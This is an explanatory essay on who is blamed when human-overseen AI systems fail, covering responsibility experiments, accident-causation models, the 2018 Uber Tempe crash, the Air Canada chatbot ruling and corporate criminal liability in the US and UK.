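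People who operate AI systems judge themselves differently from how outsiders judge them. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) asked 274 participants to supervise a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. An AI blocked the actions it classified as unsafe, leaving each participant with six, four, two or one. In the last emergency, every action led to a crash. Participants with one option felt less responsible for the crash than the others did, but having two options rather than six made no detectable difference.

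Even participants with one option could have rejected it and done nothing, but participants did this in fewer than 2% of decisions. A nurse with one minute per patient is in a similar position, because the alternative to approving is to hold up the queue. The nurse may sincerely feel that the decision was not theirs, while everyone else thinks they could have said no. The resentment this causes matters if it makes other staff less willing to report their own mistakes.

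What a company calls its software can also make managers feel less responsible. Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, tested this in a randomized experiment with 813 managers, directors and executives in human resources and finance. Each had 20 minutes to review up to five job descriptions or budget documents with deliberate errors. Everyone in the same field received the same documents. Some managers read that the documents were drafted by an AI tool they used, others by ALEX-3, an "AI employee" that reported to them, and the rest by Alex, a human employee who reported to them.

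Across the whole sample the label had no detectable effect on the main outcomes. It did have one among managers whose own companies already listed AI agents on their organization charts, about 23% of the 1,261 managers in an initial survey. In that group, compared with the "AI tool" label, the "AI employee" label had these effects:

- **Error-catching:** the share of errors that managers found fell from 37% to about 30%. On a broader score that also counts false alarms, they did 16% worse.
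- **Passing the work on:** the share who asked for another reviewer rose from 50% to about 72%, even though an unnecessary request cost them money.
- **Responsibility:** when they divided 100 points of accountability for the documents, they gave themselves about 9 fewer and the AI system about 8 more.

The label "human employee" did not make managers less careful, so the effect of the "AI employee" label was not just the ordinary effect of having a subordinate. In HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, Emma Wiles compares the AI to a spreadsheet. People who make a mistake in a spreadsheet see it as their own, but if they start calling the spreadsheet Steve, they may come to believe that Steve made it. Matthew Kropp, a co-author from the consulting firm BCG, described the managers' behaviour to Fortune (2026) as "sort of passing the buck". However, most of these managers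 were missing more than half of the errors, so asking for help was usually the right decision, and they made the right decision more often under the "AI employee" label.

The result needs some caution because, if the 23% share held in the experiment, only about 60 managers in this group saw each label. Companies also choose whether to put AI on the chart, so these managers may differ from others in unmeasured ways, although the researchers found that company size, industry and the managers' own use of AI did not produce the same pattern. The evidence on responsibility is statistically weaker than the evidence on error-catching. BCG's *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) reports 18% fewer errors found in a study of more than 1,200 managers, but omits most of these caveats, including that the effect was confined to a minority.

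This seems to contradict Nyilasy and colleagues, who found that people took more responsibility when they had an AI teammate. Their theory may explain the difference. The AI in the loan team had no rank or authority, so the human looked like the decision-maker. ALEX-3 had a name, a place on the organization chart and assigned tasks, and managers who were used to such arrangements at work may have believed that it had some real authority. If so, a company that presents its software as an "employee" gives its managers an excuse to take less responsibility.

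### What managers say when asked directly

Surveys of managers produce less agreement than the experiments do. Gaetano (2026), in *Who gets blamed when AI goes wrong?*, found that studies differed on whether blame fell on the chief technology officer, the vendor or the board. Bramwell (2026), in *Who's to Blame if AI Fails at Work?*, reports that managers in a study from the Wharton business school were split, and said it was unclear who should be responsible as companies give AI systems more autonomy. One likely reason is that respondents have different kinds of "AI failure" in mind. They might name the vendor if they imagine a defective product, or the board if they imagine a rushed purchase.

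The managers in the experiment by Wiles and colleagues were judging a specific piece of work, and their answers were much clearer. Those who believed that an AI tool had drafted the documents, and whose companies had no AI on the organization chart, assigned 62 of the 100 points to themselves, 21 to their team, 12 to the AI system and only 4 to the organization's leadership. This split is reasonable for an error in a budget document that a manager has just signed off. It would be less reasonable if the leadership had cut the time for checking, but people may divide the blame the same way in that case too.

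HFS Research and the firm Altimetrik surveyed 505 senior executives at large companies. HFS distinguishes reviewing a machine's output from owning its decisions, and argues that companies have deployed AI without designing the authority and accountability to go with it. The experiments suggest that, despite this distinction, people will treat the reviewer as the owner of the decision when something goes wrong.

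### Juries, regulators and employers

Informing people can correct some of this. In a further version of the bail experiment, Avery told half of 80 participants about research showing that people perform badly when a machine hands them a decision. Participants who weren't told leaned towards blaming the judge, at 38.3 on the same scale, while those who were told split the fault almost evenly, at 49.4. A trial judge could include similar information in the jury's instructions, or a defence lawyer could call an expert. The effect in a real trial would probably be smaller, since the other side would have its own expert. Opinions also varied more among the informed participants, and Avery suspects that some of them blamed the judge more after learning that people in the judge's position often fail.

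Who else is on trial probably matters more. A jury that tries the nurse alone can compare the nurse only with a tool that cannot be a defendant, much as Arizona's courts had only the operator before them after the Tempe crash. The nurse's lawyer would do well to show jurors the pilot results and the order for 60 checks an hour, and to name the people responsible. If jurors blame the nurse too much in a civil case, the hospital may still have to pay, because it is vicariously liable for the nurse's negligence, but in a criminal trial or a disciplinary hearing the nurse bears the penalty.

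Regulators who require a human to oversee an AI system are also choosing whom the public will blame, so the EU's requirement that overseers have competence, training and authority matters for fairness as well as safety. Ordinary observers made no allowance for a nurse's badly designed tool, so investigators have to make that allowance deliberately, by finding out what the overseer could have done before judging their actions.

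Employers can settle some questions before a failure. Nyilasy and colleagues recommend recording who may override the system and how its recommendations reach the person who decides. Wiles and colleagues recommend a named human owner for every AI agent and minimum standards of review for important decisions. After a failure, a disciplinary panel could also imagine a person in the AI's place and ask whether it would still dismiss the nurse if a senior doctor had recommended sending the patient home and the nurse had had one minute to check the recommendation. In Avery's bail experiment, replacing the AI with a person was enough to move the judge from clearly more at fault to about equally at fault.

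## How do accident researchers explain failures inside organizations?

The participants in those experiments mostly looked for whoever had the last chance to prevent the harm. Accident researchers look at earlier causes. They assume that every operator will eventually make a mistake, and ask why one mistake was enough to kill someone. In what they call an organizational accident, decisions at several levels of an organization combine to cause the harm, and the operator's error is only the last cause.

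Five models have shaped accident research. All five imply that replacing the operator does little good if nothing else changes, but for different reasons, so they lead to different predictions about the next failure.

### Five models

After studying the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the sociologist Charles Perrow wrote *Normal Accidents* (1984), which classifies technologies by their complexity and coupling. In a complex system, parts affect one another in unplanned ways that operators cannot quickly understand. In a tightly coupled system, trouble spreads fast and there is little slack in which to stop it. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a problem in one department rarely spreads to another, while a dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, and Perrow argued that in such a system small faults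 will eventually combine into an accident, whoever is at the controls. He called these accidents "normal" because he thought they were inevitable, not because they were frequent. Extra safety devices may not help, because they add more parts that can interact. Perrow concluded that society should give up some technologies.

The psychologist James Reason was more hopeful. In *Human Error* (1990) and *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997), he described an organization as protected by layers of defence, each with holes in it, like slices of Swiss cheese. An accident happens when the holes line up. Some holes are active failures, the errors of people working directly with the hazard. Others are latent conditions, weaknesses that designers or managers created earlier and that can go unnoticed for years. Reason compared punishing errors one at a time to swatting mosquitoes instead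 of draining the swamp. At the hospital, the nurse's approval is an active failure, and the turned-down alerts and the one-minute limit are latent conditions. A new nurse will also make mistakes, and the same latent conditions will still be there.

Reason's model does not explain why capable people leave the holes open. Diane Vaughan, also a sociologist, addressed this in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a booster rocket joint that rubber rings should have sealed. Engineers had seen damage to these rings on earlier flights, though the design did not allow for any. Each time they analysed the damage, judged the risk acceptable and launched again, and each safe return seemed to confirm their judgment. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. Firing rule-breakers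 would not have helped, because the people involved were mostly following NASA's procedures, and new staff learn from colleagues what counts as normal. In 2003, under different managers, NASA lost the shuttle Columbia after growing used to foam insulation breaking off and hitting the craft.

In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen pictured work as moving around inside a space with three edges: financial failure, unacceptable workload, and unsafe performance. Managers push away from financial failure and staff look for ways to save effort, and both pressures move work towards the unsafe edge. Overlapping defences hide this drift, because when someone breaches one defence, the others still hold and nothing visible happens.

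Rasmussen's example is the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. Different people had made decisions about the ship's design, cargo, passenger numbers, schedules and berths, each trying to save money or time, and none could see how their decisions combined. Together, those decisions meant that one person's ordinary lapse was enough to capsize the ferry. Rasmussen thought that if some safety measure had prevented that lapse, the accident would very likely have been "released by another cause at another point in time." Rasmussen also explained that investigators so often find a culprit anyway because staff never follow instructions to the letter, which makes it easy to find someone who broke a rule by doing what everyone did.

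Nancy Leveson, an engineer who had investigated the Therac-25 overdoses, proposed the last of the five models in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004). She treats safety as a matter of control. Every dangerous process needs limits, such as a minimum time for checking a discharge, and someone to enforce them. That person needs the authority to act, an accurate understanding of the process, and feedback on whether the limits are working. Accidents happen when this control is missing or fails, even if every component works as designed.

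| Model | Why accidents happen | If the hospital replaces only the nurse | What to change instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perrow | Small faults combine in ways nobody foresaw | Another accident is as likely, but may be of a different kind | The technology, or the decision to use it |
| Reason | Holes in several defences line up | The yearly risk stays at 20% | The pace and the alerts |
| Vaughan | Staff come to see warning signs as normal | The new nurse learns that one minute is enough | How staff judge and report odd results |
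| Rasmussen | Pressure to save money and effort moves work towards danger | The risk rises above 20% as the pace creeps up | The pressure, and how visible the danger is |
| Leveson | Nobody enforces a safety limit | The same failure recurs | Who tracks the misses and can slow the work |

These predictions all assume that the nurse was about as careful as other nurses. If the hospital's records showed one nurse missing five times as many urgent cases as colleagues working at the same pace, replacing that nurse would reduce the risk. Such a case is possible under these models but exceptional, and an investigator can check for it by comparing the nurse with colleagues.

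### The Tempe crash: the last six seconds

The crash that killed Elaine Herzberg is a good test of the models because the NTSB had both the car's data and video of the operator, Rafaela Vasquez. At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's software was on its second lap of a test route, traveling at about 44 miles per hour. The software had been driving for 19 minutes. Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk.

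| Seconds before impact | Software | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected Herzberg and classified her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Reclassified her as an unknown object, standing still | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switched between "vehicle" and "unknown" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Reclassified her as a bicycle, at first standing still and then moving along the next lane | Looking down |
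| 1.5 | Reclassified her as unknown, partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Reclassified her as a bicycle in the car's path, recognized an emergency and held off braking | Looked up about 0.2 seconds later |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Gave up control when Vasquez turned the wheel | Steering left |

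The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour, and Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds later.

The software lost track of Herzberg because it discarded an object's past positions every time it changed the classification, so she repeatedly appeared not to be moving. Its designers had also not accounted for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. Uber knew about such pedestrians, because its training course prepared operators for them, and operators told the NTSB that they encountered them routinely.

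The NTSB thought a watchful driver would have stopped in time. Officers who drove the same car along the road at night, though at only 5 miles per hour, could see a person standing at the edge of the road from 637 feet away. The investigators estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking. Vasquez left herself about one second. Her inattention was a cause of the death, whatever else went wrong.

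### The defences Uber had removed

Uber's software could have braked too, but its engineers had limited how it did so because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. When the software recognized an emergency, it waited one second before acting and did not warn the operator during that second. It then braked hard only if that would prevent the collision completely, and not to soften an unavoidable impact. Its hardest braking was about three quarters of what the car could manage on that road. This design was reasonable only if the operator was watching the road.

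The Volvo had its own emergency braking system, which could detect pedestrians. Uber switched it off whenever its software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with its system on. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 of them and slowed to under 10 miles per hour in the other three, although the simulation assumed perfect sensors. After the crash, Uber's engineers changed the frequency of their radars and agreed with Volvo on which system should take priority. By December 2018, both systems were running together.

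Until autumn 2017, each car carried a second person, who sat in the passenger seat and recorded anything unusual on a laptop. Uber then gave the driver a tablet for this work and removed the second person, which allowed it to run more cars. Wired's *'I'm the Operator'* (2022) reports that managers told operators to "crush miles", and that by late 2017 the company was covering 84,000 a week. Some employees heard that the aim was to spread labour costs over more miles, though Uber says cost was not a factor. Jonathan Barentine, who trained the operators, told the magazine that a lone operator would normally test only more mature software, and that colleagues in training were "very uneasy" about the change.

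A lone operator is also more likely to stop paying attention. People who watch a reliable automatic system gradually assume it will work, and the less often it fails, the worse they get at noticing when it does. Researchers call this automation complacency. Vasquez had completed the Tempe route 73 times. Google had seen the same problem in 2013, when it let employees try its self-driving cars on their commute. According to Wired, they typed on their phones, curled their eyelashes and fell asleep, and Google ended the trial within weeks.

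Uber could have checked how its operators were coping, because every car had a camera pointed at the driver. Vasquez looked down for 34% of the 31.5 minutes her car was moving that night. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds, on the stretch of road where the crash happened one lap later. If she drove like this on other nights, a few minutes of video would have revealed it. But the NTSB found no evidence that anyone had ever reviewed her videos, and managers usually checked only after somebody reported a problem. Her record looked good, with no reprimands and a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

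The NTSB traced these gaps to the company's safety culture, the shared values and habits that determine how an organization manages danger. Uber's self-driving division had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department, safety plan or dedicated safety manager. The head of operations also managed safety, despite having no experience in it. The division had a drug-testing policy but followed it only sporadically, and did not test Vasquez even after the crash.

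Five days before Herzberg's death, operations manager Robbie Miller emailed a warning to Uber's executives and lawyers. Corbett (2018), in *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager*, quotes Miller's complaint that a car "was damaged nearly every other day in February" and that some operators seemed badly trained. Miller also asked for a second operator in every car and a much smaller fleet, according to Wired.

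### How well do the models fit?

Rasmussen's model fits best. Engineers limited the braking to avoid false alarms, other technical staff switched off the Volvo's system to avoid interference, managers removed the second operator to put more cars on the road, and supervisors had too little time to watch videos. Each decision made safety depend a little more on the person in the driver's seat. Because there was no safety department, nobody was responsible for noticing this combined effect.

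In Leveson's model, an accident can happen without anything breaking. The sensors worked and the software did what its designers had specified, but control failed at two levels. The operator was supposed to keep the car from hitting people, but the car gave almost no warning. Managers were supposed to keep operators attentive but rarely looked at the evidence. Reason's layers also fit these facts well, but they do not explain why the company removed so many of them within a short time.

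Vaughan's model fits less well. Uber kept firing people for phone use, so it never came to regard it as acceptable. If anything became normal, it was testing with one operator, since each uneventful week made this look safe. Perrow's model fits worst, because the Tempe crash involved no mysterious interaction between parts. The NTSB's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, wrote that the crash was "predictable and avoidable."

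Uber had also more or less tried replacing operators without changing their working conditions. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 operators using their phones, retrained nine and fired nine, but in March 2018 Vasquez was looking at a phone. Wired reports that one of the fired operators, Flavio Beltran, had designed the garage poster that warned operators about phones. Beltran and another fired operator said they would not have taken the photographs they were fired for if a second person had still been in the car.

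This is weak evidence against individual punishment, because Uber rarely checked the videos, and an operator who knew that had little reason to fear dismissal. Miller, Corbett's former manager, complained in the same email that operators were rarely fired even for repeated infractions, which suggests that he wanted stricter discipline as well as safer conditions. But punishing operators consistently would have required supervisors with time to watch them, which only the company could provide.

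### Who answered for it

The NTSB named Vasquez's inattention as the "probable cause" of the crash and listed Uber's failures, Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing as contributing factors. This ranking is odd given the board's own conclusion that Uber's safety culture had contributed to Vasquez's distraction. The law bars the use of NTSB reports as evidence in civil suits for damages. The NTSB does not assign blame, but people outside the agency can easily read "probable cause" to mean "most to blame".

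On March 4, 2019, the Yavapai County Attorney wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber. The office had taken the case because prosecutors in a neighbouring county had a possible conflict of interest. The law firm Jones Day (2019) notes that the letter gave no reasons. The letter came more than eight months before the NTSB published its findings on Uber's safety culture. In *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car* (Wamsley, 2019), law professor Bryant Walker Smith cautioned that the letter did not exonerate Uber or put its conduct beyond criticism. Prosecutors could still have charged individual managers, but they charged only Vasquez. Uber had settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash.

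In September 2020 prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide (*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, Arizona State Law Journal). On July 28, 2023, more than five years after the crash, she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. A court can reduce the conviction from a felony to a misdemeanour if she completes probation.

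At the hearing reported in NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment in pedestrian* (2023), the two sides' arguments closely matched the dispute between blaming individuals and blaming organizations. The prosecutor said Vasquez had "one job and one job only", which was to watch the road. Her lawyer replied that a crash was only a matter of time once Uber had put her in the car without a second employee, and asked for six months of unsupervised probation.

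They also disagreed about what she had been looking at. Phone records showed that her account had streamed a television show throughout the trip. Her lawyers said that the phone streaming the show was on the passenger seat and that she was reading a messaging program for Uber employees on her work phone. If so, her employer's software had helped to distract her. Because of the plea, no jury decided the question.

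The conviction cannot explain the safety improvements at Uber, because they came first. By the time the company resumed testing on public roads in December 2018, it had restored the second operator and the Volvo's automatic braking, removed the one-second delay, and set up a safety department under an experienced manager. A new camera system sounded a chime and alerted a supervisor when a driver looked away for several seconds. Uber tested only on a one-mile loop, at up to 25 miles per hour. The company had stopped testing the day after the crash, Arizona's governor had suspended its permission to test a week later, and the death was news around the world. Nobody can say how much each of these events contributed to the improvements.

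### Do systems explanations excuse everyone?

If bad conditions explain the nurse's mistake, budget pressure presumably explains the manager's decision to set them, and competition or government funding explains the budget. Followed far enough, this argument leaves nobody responsible. Reason shared some of this worry. In his 1997 book, he suggests that researchers may have gone too far in tracing accidents to decisions distant in time and place, since many organizations make the same decisions and have no accident.

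One reply is that explaining an action does not excuse it. Thompson's test for individuals, based on causation, ignorance and compulsion, still applies at every level, with different results for different people. The executive who approved the hospital's tool had more choices and more information than the nurse. Investigators who use systems models may even find more people at fault, because Leveson's method requires them to ask who was supposed to enforce each limit and why they did not.

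The objection does succeed against a lazy version of the systems approach that blames everything on "the culture". Vasquez's case shows why. Her employer gave her a dull task at which people are known to fail, and hardly supervised her. These conditions explain a drifting gaze or a glance at a message. They are a weaker explanation for watching a television show that ran for the whole trip, if she was watching it. It seems fair that she bore some responsibility. But she looks like a scapegoat, in Yeager's sense of a guilty person who bears more than their share of the blame, because no one who had removed the other defences was charged.

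The models are also hard to prove wrong. After any accident, investigators can find a latent condition, a budget pressure or a missing control, because every organization has them. If there has been no accident, a proponent can say that one is coming. The NTSB examined Uber closely because someone had died, and did not examine a rival test programme with a clean record for comparison. Rasmussen's paper has the same problem, because its evidence for drift comes largely from famous disasters, including Bhopal, Chernobyl and Zeebrugge, and it includes little about companies that faced the same pressure without a disaster.

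A group at Berkeley studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which are complex and tightly coupled but have few serious accidents, and argued against Perrow that training and overlapping checks can keep such systems safe. Scott Sagan compared the two views in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. There had been no accidental nuclear detonation, which seemed to support the Berkeley group, but Sagan found a long record of near misses that fitted Perrow's view better. Near misses are useful evidence because they are much more common than disasters.

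The systems explanation's most important claim about repeat failures can be tested. A hospital could keep some nurses at 60 checks an hour and move others to 15, using test cases instead of real patients, and count how many of the tool's errors each group catches. If the slower pace made no difference, or if a few careless nurses accounted for nearly all the misses at either pace, the systems explanation would be wrong for that hospital.

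### Applying the models to AI incidents

Researchers have recently started to apply these models to AI systems, mostly to find hazards before an accident. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Simon Mylius (2025) applied a method based on Leveson's model to an AI agent that worked inside a company and might leak sensitive information. The analyst maps who or what controls each process, lists the ways each control could be unsafe, and then works out what would cause them. Mylius found that the method could reveal causes a less structured analysis may miss. In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Roel Dobbe (2025) argues more broadly that researchers who look only at the AI model will miss dangers that come from how people and institutions use it.

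In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Carson Ezell, Xavier Roberts-Gaal and Alan Chan (2025) sort the causes of failures into problems in the system itself, problems in its surroundings (such as malicious instructions hidden in a web page) and errors in the agent's reasoning (such as misunderstanding a request). Investigators need activity logs and details of the agent's tools to tell these apart, but public reports usually lack them. Without logs, an inquiry at the hospital would also be more likely to stop at the nurse, whose approval is on record.

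None of this work has yet shown that organizations using these methods have fewer repeat failures, but it does make one of Rasmussen's points more pressing. A human check on an AI system is a defence that can disappear without anyone noticing, because when the tool is right, nurses get the same result whether or not they read the records. The better the tool, the longer this can go on. A hospital could expose the problem by occasionally adding an invented patient with an obviously wrong recommendation and counting how many nurses approve it. If most did, the hospital would learn that its workload was dangerous before a patient died.

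## When does the law reach the employee, the organization or both?

Accident researchers can trace a death to a heavy workload or a missing alert, but a court can only hold a person or an organization liable. Civil courts, which order compensation, can usually hold the organization liable even if nobody can say which employee was at fault. Criminal courts usually have to find a guilty individual before they can convict the organization, so they struggle with accidents that have organizational causes.

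### Why victims sue the employer

If the dead patient's family sues, its simplest claim is that the nurse was negligent and that the hospital must pay under vicarious liability. H2O, a library of open legal textbooks, quotes the standard American rule that an employer is liable for any tort (a civil wrong such as negligence) that an employee commits "while acting within the scope of employment". The hospital can still be liable even if the nurse broke one of its rules. In California, even an employee's malicious acts can fall within that scope, according to the state jury instruction *CACI No. 3701. Tort Liability Asserted Against Principal*, reproduced on Justia.

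The nurse also remains personally liable. The family can sue either or both, but cannot collect the same damages twice. It will usually sue the hospital, which has more money and gets less sympathy from jurors.

The family may not know whose mistake it was. In *Cassidy v Ministry of Health*, an English case from 1951, a patient went into hospital with two stiff fingers and left with four stiff fingers. He could not show which member of staff had been careless. The Court of Appeal held the hospital liable because it was responsible for everyone who had treated him and had not shown that they took proper care. This removes much of the problem of many hands from civil claims, since the family does not have to prove whether the nurse, the IT lead, the manager or the executive was at fault. If none of them was negligent, the hospital is not vicariously liable, and the family's lawyers would have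 to argue that it broke its own duty by running an unsafe system.

An employer that has paid damages can in principle try to recover the money from the employee, a claim known as indemnity. In the 1957 English case *Lister v Romford Ice*, a lorry driver had reversed into his father, who worked for the same company. The company's insurers paid the father, then sued the son in the company's name and recovered the money. British insurers later agreed not to bring such claims unless the employee had colluded or acted wilfully. California's labour code, by contrast, generally requires employers to cover losses that employees incur in doing their jobs. Damages are therefore a small risk to a nurse compared with dismissal or the loss of a licence.

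### The airline and its chatbot

Vicarious liability requires an employee who did something wrong. Air Canada tried to use this requirement in a dispute over a chatbot on its website. In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot about bereavement fares. It answered that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of buying a ticket. Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36 and applied within days, but the airline did not allow claims after travel. An Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but pointed out that its answer had linked to the correct policy.

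In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity and called it "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. He awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

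Rivers treated the chatbot's answer as the airline's own statement and found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate. He did not ask which employee had written, tested or bought the chatbot. If other courts reason the same way, a deployer cannot create a responsibility gap in civil law by replacing an employee with software.

A small-claims decision does not bind other courts, and Air Canada argued its case poorly. It offered no information about how the chatbot worked and did not produce the contract terms it relied on. The facts were also simple, because no human reviewed the chatbot's answer before the customer saw it. At the hospital, the nurse approved the tool's recommendation, so the hospital's lawyers might argue that the nurse made the decision. This would not help them against the family, because the hospital is also responsible for the nurse's actions.

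### Negligence with one minute to decide

Whether the nurse was negligent is a harder question. American courts sometimes use a formula named after the judge Learned Hand. Under this formula, someone is negligent if they skip a precaution whose burden is smaller than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the loss.

Suppose that returning to four minutes per check would take three more nurses, costing $400,000 a year, and that a court values a death at $10 million. The slower pace cuts the yearly chance of a fatal miss from 20% to 5%, which avoids an expected loss of $1.5 million a year (15% of $10 million). Because this exceeds the cost of the nurses, the hospital was negligent to keep the faster pace. The nurse could not hire anyone, and could spend four minutes on each patient only by leaving 45 of every hour's 60 patients waiting, some of whom may have needed urgent care.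 A court applying the same formula could therefore find the hospital negligent but not the nurse.

Htin argues in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* that if a hospital buys a tool because it detects patterns in scans that doctors cannot see, no amount of effort would let a doctor check its output. The burden of precaution, B, is then in effect infinite. Htin warns that rules requiring people to oversee such systems make a breach of duty inevitable. That seems too strong, because negligence law does not require the impossible. The greater danger is hindsight. Htin points out that courts may infer from the accident itself that someone failed to take a precaution, and Avery's experiments suggest that jurors would look first at the person who made the final decision.

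Htin proposes defining the deployer's duty more precisely. A deployer would be negligent if it put a person in charge of checking an AI system without designing the job around human limits. To meet this duty, it could have the overseer record a judgment before seeing the tool's recommendation, or train staff on examples of the tool failing. These are proposals, not settled law. They would help the nurse because the court would focus less on what happened in one minute and more on what the hospital had done beforehand.

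### When a US company is guilty of a crime

In 1909 the US Supreme Court ruled that courts may attribute agents' knowledge and purposes to the corporation they act for. *The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm*, a law-review article, treats this decision as the start of the modern rule. Under the attribution test in the Department of Justice's *Principles of Federal Prosecution Of Business Organizations*, part of its manual for prosecutors, the employee must have acted within the scope of their duties and intended, at least in part, to benefit the company.

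A company can be convicted of an employee's crime even if the employee meant to benefit it only slightly. In a 1985 case, a company argued that an employee of its subsidiary had broken the law to further his own career. The appeals court upheld the company's conviction because his promotion depended on the company doing well. The employee's rank does not matter. Luskin (2020) points out in *Caring About Corporate Due Care* that a company can be guilty of conduct that it had specifically prohibited and that the employee took great trouble to hide.

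Normally, however, at least one employee must meet every element of the crime, including the guilty state of mind. Nyquist, Bronstein and Woldemichael (2026), in *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics*, give an example that falls outside this rule. One employee certifies to a government agency that the company has no conflict of interest with a contractor. Another knows about the conflict but not the certificate. The company has made a false statement, but no single employee both made it and knew it was false.

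Some courts decide what a company knew by adding together what all its employees knew. In the leading case on this "collective knowledge" rule, from 1987, the Bank of New England had failed to report large cash transactions. An appeals court approved an instruction telling jurors that if three employees each knew a different part of the reporting requirement, the bank knew all of it. Without this rule, a company could protect itself by dividing up information so that no single employee knew everything.

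Courts disagree about the rule, and they have generally refused to extend it from knowledge to intent. Even the Bank of New England had a guilty employee, a head teller who understood the requirement and once chose not to file a report because the customer was "a good customer". In 2010 another appeals court, in a civil fraud case against the contractor SAIC, refused to let the government combine innocent knowledge held by different employees. When prosecutors charged the utility PG&E with willfully breaking pipeline safety law, the judge let the indictment stand even though the prosecutors had told the grand jury to consider the actions of all the company's employees. But at trial the judge told jurors they could find willfulness only if a particular employee had acted willfully.

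Nyquist and colleagues conclude that the rule plays a limited role, if any, in crimes that require intent. They work for a firm that defends companies, but the cases they describe support their conclusion. It also fits current federal policy, since officials said in 2025 that they did not want to hold companies liable for knowledge scattered among their staff.

### Executives who did not take part

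Under a few US statutes, courts can convict an executive who neither took part in a violation nor knew of it. In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of the president of a company that had shipped adulterated and misbranded drugs. The jury had convicted him even though it could not agree about the company.

The U.S. Supreme Court explained this responsible-officer doctrine more fully in *United States v. Park* (1975). John Park was president of Acme Markets, a food chain with about 36,000 employees and 874 shops. In 1970 regulators wrote to him about rodents in a Philadelphia warehouse, and in 1971 they found similar conditions in Baltimore. Acme pleaded guilty, but Park went to trial and argued that he had delegated sanitation to dependable subordinates. The jury convicted him, and the judge fined him $50 on each of five counts.

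The Supreme Court upheld the conviction. Prosecutors had to show that Park's position gave him the authority and responsibility to prevent or correct the violation and that he had failed to do so, but not that he knew about it. A defendant may argue that he was "powerless" to prevent the violation, and once he offers evidence of this, prosecutors must prove that he had the power. Justice Stewart, dissenting, agreed that the test should be close to negligence, but thought the trial judge had left the jury to decide for itself what "responsible" meant.

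The doctrine bases liability on having the power to prevent the harm, whereas a moral crumple zone puts the blame on the person closest to it. A nurse with one minute per patient would have a good defence, and the executive would not. But the doctrine applies mainly to statutes protecting public health and welfare, such as the one on food, drugs and medical devices. An executive whose company sold a defective triage device might be at risk, but one whose hospital used the device badly probably would not be, because that statute does not make careless treatment of patients an offence.

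Federal enforcement may also be weakening. According to *Changes in Approach to Criminal Liability*, by Johnson, Bienvenu and colleagues, a presidential order of May 2025 describes strict-liability offences, which require no guilty state of mind, as "generally disfavored". *Is This the Death Knell of Strict Liability Crimes*, by the law firm Faegre Drinker, suggests that regulators might therefore refer fewer food and drug cases for prosecution. *Park* remains good law despite the order.

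### The United Kingdom's new rule

For decades, prosecutors in England could usually convict a company of a crime requiring a guilty mind only by proving that someone who was its "directing mind and will" had committed it. In *Tesco v Nattrass* (1971), a shop had failed to honour an advertised price for washing powder. The House of Lords held that the shop manager's carelessness was not Tesco's own, because he was too junior. According to the Crown Prosecution Service's *Corporate Prosecutions*, the High Court confirmed in a 2018 case against Barclays that the person must have full discretion to act independently of the board in the relevant matter. The test made large companies harder to convict than small ones, because the owner of a three-person firm is clearly its directing mind.

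Section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026, in force since June 29, 2026, largely removes that obstacle. When a senior manager commits any crime while acting within their actual or apparent authority, the organization is also guilty of it. A similar rule had applied to economic crimes since December 2023. Osborne Clarke's *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 widens corporate criminal liability* (2026) explains that a senior manager is anyone, whatever their job title, who plays a significant role in managing or making decisions about the whole or a substantial part of the organization's activities. The hospital's executive would almost certainly qualify, and the manager who set the pace might, depending on how much of the hospital's work passes through triage.

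The organization can be guilty of a crime it did not authorize if the manager was doing the kind of thing that people in that job do, such as a finance director making statements about the accounts. As in the United States, a good compliance programme is no defence. But Slaughter and May's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) notes that British prosecutors, unlike American ones, do not have to prove that the manager intended to benefit the company. In theory, a firm could be guilty of a fraud in which a senior manager stole its money.

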